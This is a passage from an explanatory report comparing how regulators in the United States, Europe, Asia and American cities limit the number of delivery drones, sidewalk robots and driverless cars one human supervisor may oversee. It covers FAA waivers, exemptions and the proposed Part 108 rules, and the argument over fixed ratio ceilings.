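Coco says it expanded to thousands of shops and restaurants without training their staff, according to Sacra's *Coco Robots Plug Into Restaurant Routines*. That shows loading a robot is easy to learn, but it could still take staff time. Kim told 전 that Baemin would not consider a robot service good if it gave shop owners new work, and that the company was testing this before extending the service to restaurants. Baemin's robots now deliver from its own grocery store, so the company pays for loading them.

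Unpaid passers-by also help. In Seoul, couriers and other street workers moved obstacles or cleared a path before a robot arrived. After a Serve robot drove into a planted area in Los Angeles, the Sherwood News reporter and a bystander put it back on the pavement, where it stayed for at least five minutes. A Serve manager said people often help its robots when they get stuck. If the software does not record these rescues, the company will underestimate how often its robots need help and may set the ratio too high for streets where nobody is around to help.

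## How regulators limit the ratio

Regulators limit the supervision ratio in three ways. Some set a fixed limit on vehicles per supervisor. Others approve a number for each company after reviewing its evidence. The rest require companies to supervise adequately and let them choose the number. American drone rules began with a fixed limit of one drone per pilot. For deliveries, the FAA now relies on individual approvals and has proposed a general duty to supervise adequately, with no set number. Most sidewalk robot laws have imposed only a general duty from the start.

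### One drone per pilot

Part 107, the FAA's basic rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), prohibits anyone from flying more than one drone at a time, or acting as the responsible pilot or observer for more than one (*14 C.F.R. § 107.35*). According to FAA guidance reproduced by Rupprecht Law, this limit applies even when software flies the drone and the pilot only watches.

The FAA can waive its limit of one drone per pilot. Some police departments have waivers that allow one pilot to fly up to four. Wing also holds a *Certificate of Waiver* from the limit. The FAA's *Grant of Exemption* (2024) went to Hylio, a Texas company that had asked to have one pilot fly three heavier farm drones without an observer.

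The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline contains a larger number. From 19 November 2025 to 2 July 2027, one pilot may fly up to ten aircraft beyond visual line of sight. It would be easy to mistake this for Zipline's delivery ratio, but the conditions describe something much closer to a test range:

- Observers must continuously watch the airspace for at least two miles (3.2 km) around each aircraft.
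- The pilot must be inside the operating area, not in a distant control centre.
- Flights with several aircraft may take place only where nobody but the participants has access.
- Each aircraft must have an independent system that can end the flight safely if the control system fails.
- Flights must stop if the pilot loses contact with an observer, an outside aircraft enters the area or the GPS signal fails.
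- No flight may carry another party's property for payment.

If covering the airspace took four observers, five people would be overseeing ten aircraft, or two aircraft each. The ban on paid cargo also means that the ratio in the waiver doesn't apply to commercial flights. But the waiver shows that the FAA will let one pilot handle ten of Zipline's aircraft when other people watch the sky, and the flights may give Zipline evidence for a higher ratio elsewhere.

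### The ratios for paid deliveries

A Part 107 waiver cannot authorize paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight, as PwC Consulting (2025) explains in *多数機同時運航 海外調査レポート*, a study of multi-drone flights for the Japanese agency NEDO. These deliveries require a certificate under Part 135, which covers charter airlines and similar businesses. The FAA wrote the Part 135 rules for crewed aircraft, so it exempts drone companies from requirements that make no sense for drones, such as keeping a flight manual on board, and attaches separate conditions to each exemption.

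PwC collected the ratios that companies were using from FAA and NASA presentations, news reports and interviews:

| Company | Country | Drones per pilot | Date of PwC's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | United States | 16 | December 2023 |
| Zipline | United States | 6 | December 2023 |
| Amazon | United States | 4 | February 2025 |
| UPS Flight Forward, Causey, DroneUp | United States | 1 | By early 2025 |
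| Swoop Aero | Australia | 5 | December 2023 |
| Manna | Ireland | 3, with 4 planned | November 2024 |

Some of these figures are probably out of date. Zipline's applied mainly to its older fixed-wing aircraft, and the FAA may since have approved a higher ratio for the model that now delivers to American homes. Zipline has a strong reason to ask for one, because its Arizona plan would put about 200 aircraft in the air over each area at peak times. That would take 34 pilots per area at 6:1 but only 13 at 16:1.

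The approved numbers are well below what the companies say their systems can handle. Amazon told PwC that its system could support more than four drones per pilot, Manna said up to 20, and Swoop Aero has said 30. These claims are about software, and Manna was still testing how many drones its staff could manage. Wing's pilots supervised an average of 76 drones in the Oregon State University simulation, nearly five times the 16 in PwC's table, but none of the simulated drones needed individual help.

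Regulation, rather than software, probably explains why Manna's supervision ratio differed between Ireland and Texas. In Ireland, one person supervised three drones without observers. In Texas, where Manna flew under waivers and could not charge for deliveries, each pilot had one drone and observers were present.

Working from a control room does not by itself raise the ratio. In an exemption document for UPS Flight Forward, the FAA describes the company's plan for a remote centre with several pilot stations and a supervisor's station, but PwC lists UPS at one drone per pilot.

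#### What the FAA asks for

An applicant must describe its planned operation and submit its manuals, training programme and safety analysis. The FAA then checks whether the training works in practice. According to PwC, a pilot's training must cover the largest number of aircraft and launch sites that the company will assign to that pilot. This is sensible, because practising with only four drones does not show that a pilot can manage 16.

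The controls also affect how many aircraft one pilot can oversee. When PwC studied Zipline, the company's pilots could choose from seven commands, including ones to hold, return to base or release the parachute. They could send a command to one aircraft or to all of their aircraft at once, which saves work only when all of them need the same command.

PwC also describes a newer version of Amazon's exemption that requires monthly reporting of the rates of avoidance manoeuvres, returns to base and emergency landings. These rates are more useful for deciding the ratio than a clean injury record. If emergency landings become rarer while the fleet grows, the FAA has a reason to allow more aircraft per pilot.

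The main weakness of individual approval is that outsiders cannot easily tell why one company is allowed a higher ratio than another. The FAA may have had more confidence in Wing's software than in Amazon's, or less concern about Wing's aircraft, which are much lighter. Amazon may also have asked for a lower ratio.

Individual approval is also slow, but a new kind of waiver may make it faster. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026), the FAA published a notice in April on how it will use the power Congress gave it to waive any of its regulations for drones. Applicants for this waiver must meet the same safety standard as applicants for an exemption, but they don't have to show that their flights would benefit the public.

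### Thresholds of five and 20

In March 2022 an FAA advisory committee proposed a way to link the ratio to automation. The committee had more than 90 members from companies, research institutions and other organizations. It defined four levels of automation, and at the highest one people would be unable to intervene at all. PwC reports these thresholds for small drones:

- At level 2, a company would need an operating certificate if one pilot had more than five aircraft.
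- At level 3, which involves more automation, it would need one if a pilot had more than 20.

A company could exceed these numbers, but only after the FAA had examined it more closely. The FAA would then decide what the company could do based on the evidence. This avoids both a long review for every small operation and an arbitrary limit on large ones.

The thresholds have a weak basis. The committee took the threshold of five from a 2019 FAA safety document and waivers the agency had granted in 2017, and the threshold of 20 from FAA documents for members seeking approval for their aircraft. Both therefore reflect what the FAA had already accepted rather than experiments on how many drones a person can supervise.

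The committee considered the number of aircraft per pilot the biggest factor in an operation's complexity. This is compatible with the Oregon State University results, because a large fleet complicates planning, maintenance and emergencies even if the pilot's workload at the screen is low.

In 2023 another advisory committee asked the FAA to adopt the most urgent parts of the proposal early. The agency rejected most of the committee's suggestions for simpler procedures and told companies to look at the conditions in its recent exemptions instead.

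### Part 108: a duty with no number

The FAA (2025) published its proposed Part 108 rules on 7 August 2025. They would cover routine flights beyond visual line of sight and gradually replace the waivers and exemptions that delivery companies use now.

The largest change is that responsibility for the safety of the flight would move from the pilot, under Part 107, to the company, under Part 108. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions through which the company would meet this responsibility. The *operations supervisor* would be a manager with overall responsibility for safety, training and compliance. *Flight coordinators* would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The supervision ratio is therefore the number of aircraft per flight coordinator, not per operations supervisor.

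Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that such certification does not suit the highly autonomous aircraft it has in mind. A pilot controls a crewed aircraft from the cockpit, while a flight coordinator would mostly monitor the software that flies the drone. Coordinators would still need training, and the Transportation Security Administration could require a background check with fingerprinting.

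The FAA's proposed rule sets no maximum number of aircraft per coordinator. Under §108.210(b), as summarized in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025), a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. According to the fact sheet, the FAA would evaluate proposals to fly several drones case by case, so it would keep some control over the number.

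The reference to emergencies could limit the ratio considerably. A coordinator may have almost nothing to do for each drone on an ordinary day, but may have to check that dozens of them are landing in suitable places if the airspace closes suddenly. A company that sets its ratio by the ordinary workload would not meet the duty.

Under Part 108, a company could deliver packages with a simple permit if its fleet had no more than 100 aircraft, each weighing up to 55 pounds. A larger fleet or a riskier operation would require an operating certificate, which involves a more thorough review and a formal system for managing safety. The 100-aircraft limit restricts how many aircraft a faulty software update could affect, but it does not set the ratio, because the company could employ one coordinator or 20.

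#### Whether the FAA could enforce it

A duty to assign each coordinator a safe number of aircraft is hard to enforce if nobody knows what number is safe. But companies would have to record the date, time and duration of every flight and the names of the staff assigned to it, so an inspector could work out how many aircraft each coordinator was assigned at any minute.

Companies would also have to report unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and any flight that caused more than $500 in damage. If the FAA combined these reports with the staffing records, it could compare incident rates at 10:1 and 30:1. The comparison would need care, because companies would probably use the higher ratio on their easiest routes.

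Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* criticizes the FAA for promising "scalable" operations without defining the word, which could lead companies to apply different standards. Its example definition includes the ability to control at least 50 drones at once. Such a definition would clarify what the rules are meant to make possible, but not how many drones are too many for one coordinator.

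The final rule, due by 7 December 2026, went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs for review on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, Ryan reports. When the FAA reopened public comments in January, it asked about right of way and the devices that make aircraft visible to each other, not about staffing. The paragraph on flight coordinators may therefore have changed little, but the final text could still include a number.

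### Drones in other countries

PwC reports that in Canada one pilot may fly up to five drones within sight without special permission, as long as the manufacturer designed the control station for this. Flying more than five, or any number beyond visual line of sight, requires an individual certificate. Five is therefore a threshold for closer review, as in the American committee's proposal.

European authorities generally use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It rates the risk to people on the ground based on the drone's size and energy and the number of people below, and the risk in the air based on the type of airspace. The two ratings determine which safety measures the company must take.

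The method gives a drone the same risk rating whether its supervisor oversees one aircraft or 20, so national authorities have had to judge the ratio themselves. Companies told PwC that Ireland had approved flights with several drones per person based on this assessment, while Germany had not. In Ireland, a company that wants to add drones must run tests and show how one person can control the risk.

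Australia's standard conditions allow a person to operate only one drone at a time, but its regulator approved five per pilot for Swoop Aero. Among other limits, the approval restricted flights to fixed hours and to within 60 km of either of two bases. In March 2025, Japan had no specific rule on how many drones one pilot could operate. PwC found no company there that flew several drones at once over people and beyond visual line of sight.

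### Sidewalk robots

American states regulate sidewalk robots mainly through limits on weight, speed and location. Their supervision rules are short, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Ohio requires a person to be actively controlling or monitoring the robot, while Texas requires only that someone acting for the company be able to monitor or control it.

Neither Texas nor Ohio sets a maximum number of robots per supervisor. A company whose supervisors respond to alerts clearly satisfies the Texas law. Whether it satisfies Ohio's depends on what "monitoring" means. If having the robot's status on a screen is enough, one supervisor can monitor 20 robots or more. If somebody must watch the video, one supervisor can properly monitor only a few, and the law would limit the ratio almost as firmly as a numerical cap.

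Cities can be much stricter. San Francisco's 2017 ordinance allowed companies to test robots only with a person within 30 feet (9 metres). It also limited each company to three robots and the whole city to nine. An attendant can't stay within 9 metres of robots on different routes, so the distance rule effectively kept the ratio close to 1:1.

South Korea's rules mainly cover the robot and do not set a ratio of robots to supervisors. Since November 2023, a robot has been allowed to use pavements as a pedestrian does if it passes a safety certification with 16 criteria, weighs no more than 500 kg and travels no faster than 15 km/h. Its operators must operate it accurately and without endangering others. Baemin went from two or three robots per supervisor to more than 20 while these rules were in force.

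Japan changed its traffic law in April 2023 to allow remotely operated robots on pavements at up to 6 km/h. A company notifies the prefecture's public safety commission before it starts. The remote operator must use the controls reliably and drive the robot in a way and at a speed that do not endanger others. This duty is personal, unlike the company duty in Part 108, so an operator supervising too many robots could be at fault for a ratio the employer chose.

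Germany and China differ on whether to limit the ratio for driverless road vehicles. Germany's 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor" who can approve a manoeuvre or switch off the driving system, but it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. Under 2023 guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport, a driverless taxi company that uses remote safety staff must have at least one for every three cars.

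| Place and vehicle | What the rules require of people | Maximum per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, sidewalk robots | Active control or monitoring | None |
| Texas, sidewalk robots | Ability to monitor or control | None |
| San Francisco, robot tests (2017) | A person within 9 metres | None stated, but close to one in practice |
| South Korea, sidewalk robots | Accurate and safe operation | None |
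| Japan, sidewalk robots | Reliable and safe remote operation | None |
| Germany, driverless road vehicles | A technical supervisor | None |
| China, driverless taxis | Remote safety staff | 3 |

### The dispute over fixed ceilings

The best argument for a ceiling is that an inspector can check it quickly. If the limit is 10:1 and 60 robots are on the street, at least six people must be on duty. If the rule instead required adequate supervision, the inspector would also need to know how often the robots request help, how long they wait and what happens in an emergency. In practice, a court might end up deciding whether the supervision was adequate, after someone had been hurt.

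A limit on the ratio also protects careful companies from competitors who cut staff too early. A company that goes from 5 robots per supervisor to 20 before its robots are ready can charge less than one that waits. Holding both companies to 5 removes that advantage.

A ceiling is harder to manipulate than a vague duty, but a company could still try by counting staff who are on a break or busy with other work, or by leaving out robots that are waiting for orders. The rule therefore has to define a supervisor on duty and a vehicle in service, and the company has to keep records of both. The ten-aircraft figure in Zipline's waiver is misleading without the waiver's conditions.

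China's Ministry of Transport is the firmest supporter of a numerical limit. The American advisory committee's thresholds would only have triggered a closer review. The Oregon State researchers, however, doubt that the number of highly automated drones is what limits a pilot. The FAA's proposal sets no universal figure, though the agency would still review individual plans.

The main objection is that the same number can be too low for one fleet and too high for another. Suppose a city sets a ceiling of 10:1, and each request for help takes three minutes:

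| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per robot | One every 2 hours | One every 15 minutes |
| Work for one supervisor with ten robots | 15 minutes an hour | 120 minutes an hour |
| Ratio at which the supervisor is busy 70% of the time | 28:1 | 3.5:1 |

Fleet A must pay supervisors who are idle three-quarters of the time. Fleet B complies with the law even though its supervisors have twice as much work as they can do, and after an accident its owner could cite the legal limit as evidence that the staffing was adequate.

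The number of robots one person can supervise also depends on the interface and the task. A better display may cut the time needed to help a robot from three minutes to one, which would triple the number of robots one person can help. If a rule lets robots cross a road only while someone watches, crossings could take up most of that person's time, even if the robots never get stuck. A single maximum ratio doesn't account for better displays or supervised crossings.

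A low limit also makes supervision more expensive. In the earlier example of a fully used robot fleet, supervision would cost $4 per delivery at China's taxi ratio of 3:1, compared with 60 cents at 20:1. The extra cost may be worth paying while a technology is new, but the extra people do not protect against every kind of failure. If Baidu was complying with the 3:1 limit when its taxis stopped in Wuhan, it had at least one remote worker for every three taxis, yet some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

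Regulators can avoid some of these problems by setting a low limit at first and raising it for companies that provide good evidence. The FAA has effectively done this with delivery drones, though it hasn't published a common scale. A city could do the same for sidewalk robots by allowing five per supervisor at first, then more if the company's records show that robots rarely wait long for help and seldom fail to request it when they need it. The city would need staff who can check those records, which may be why many local rules limit the number of robots rather than the ratio.
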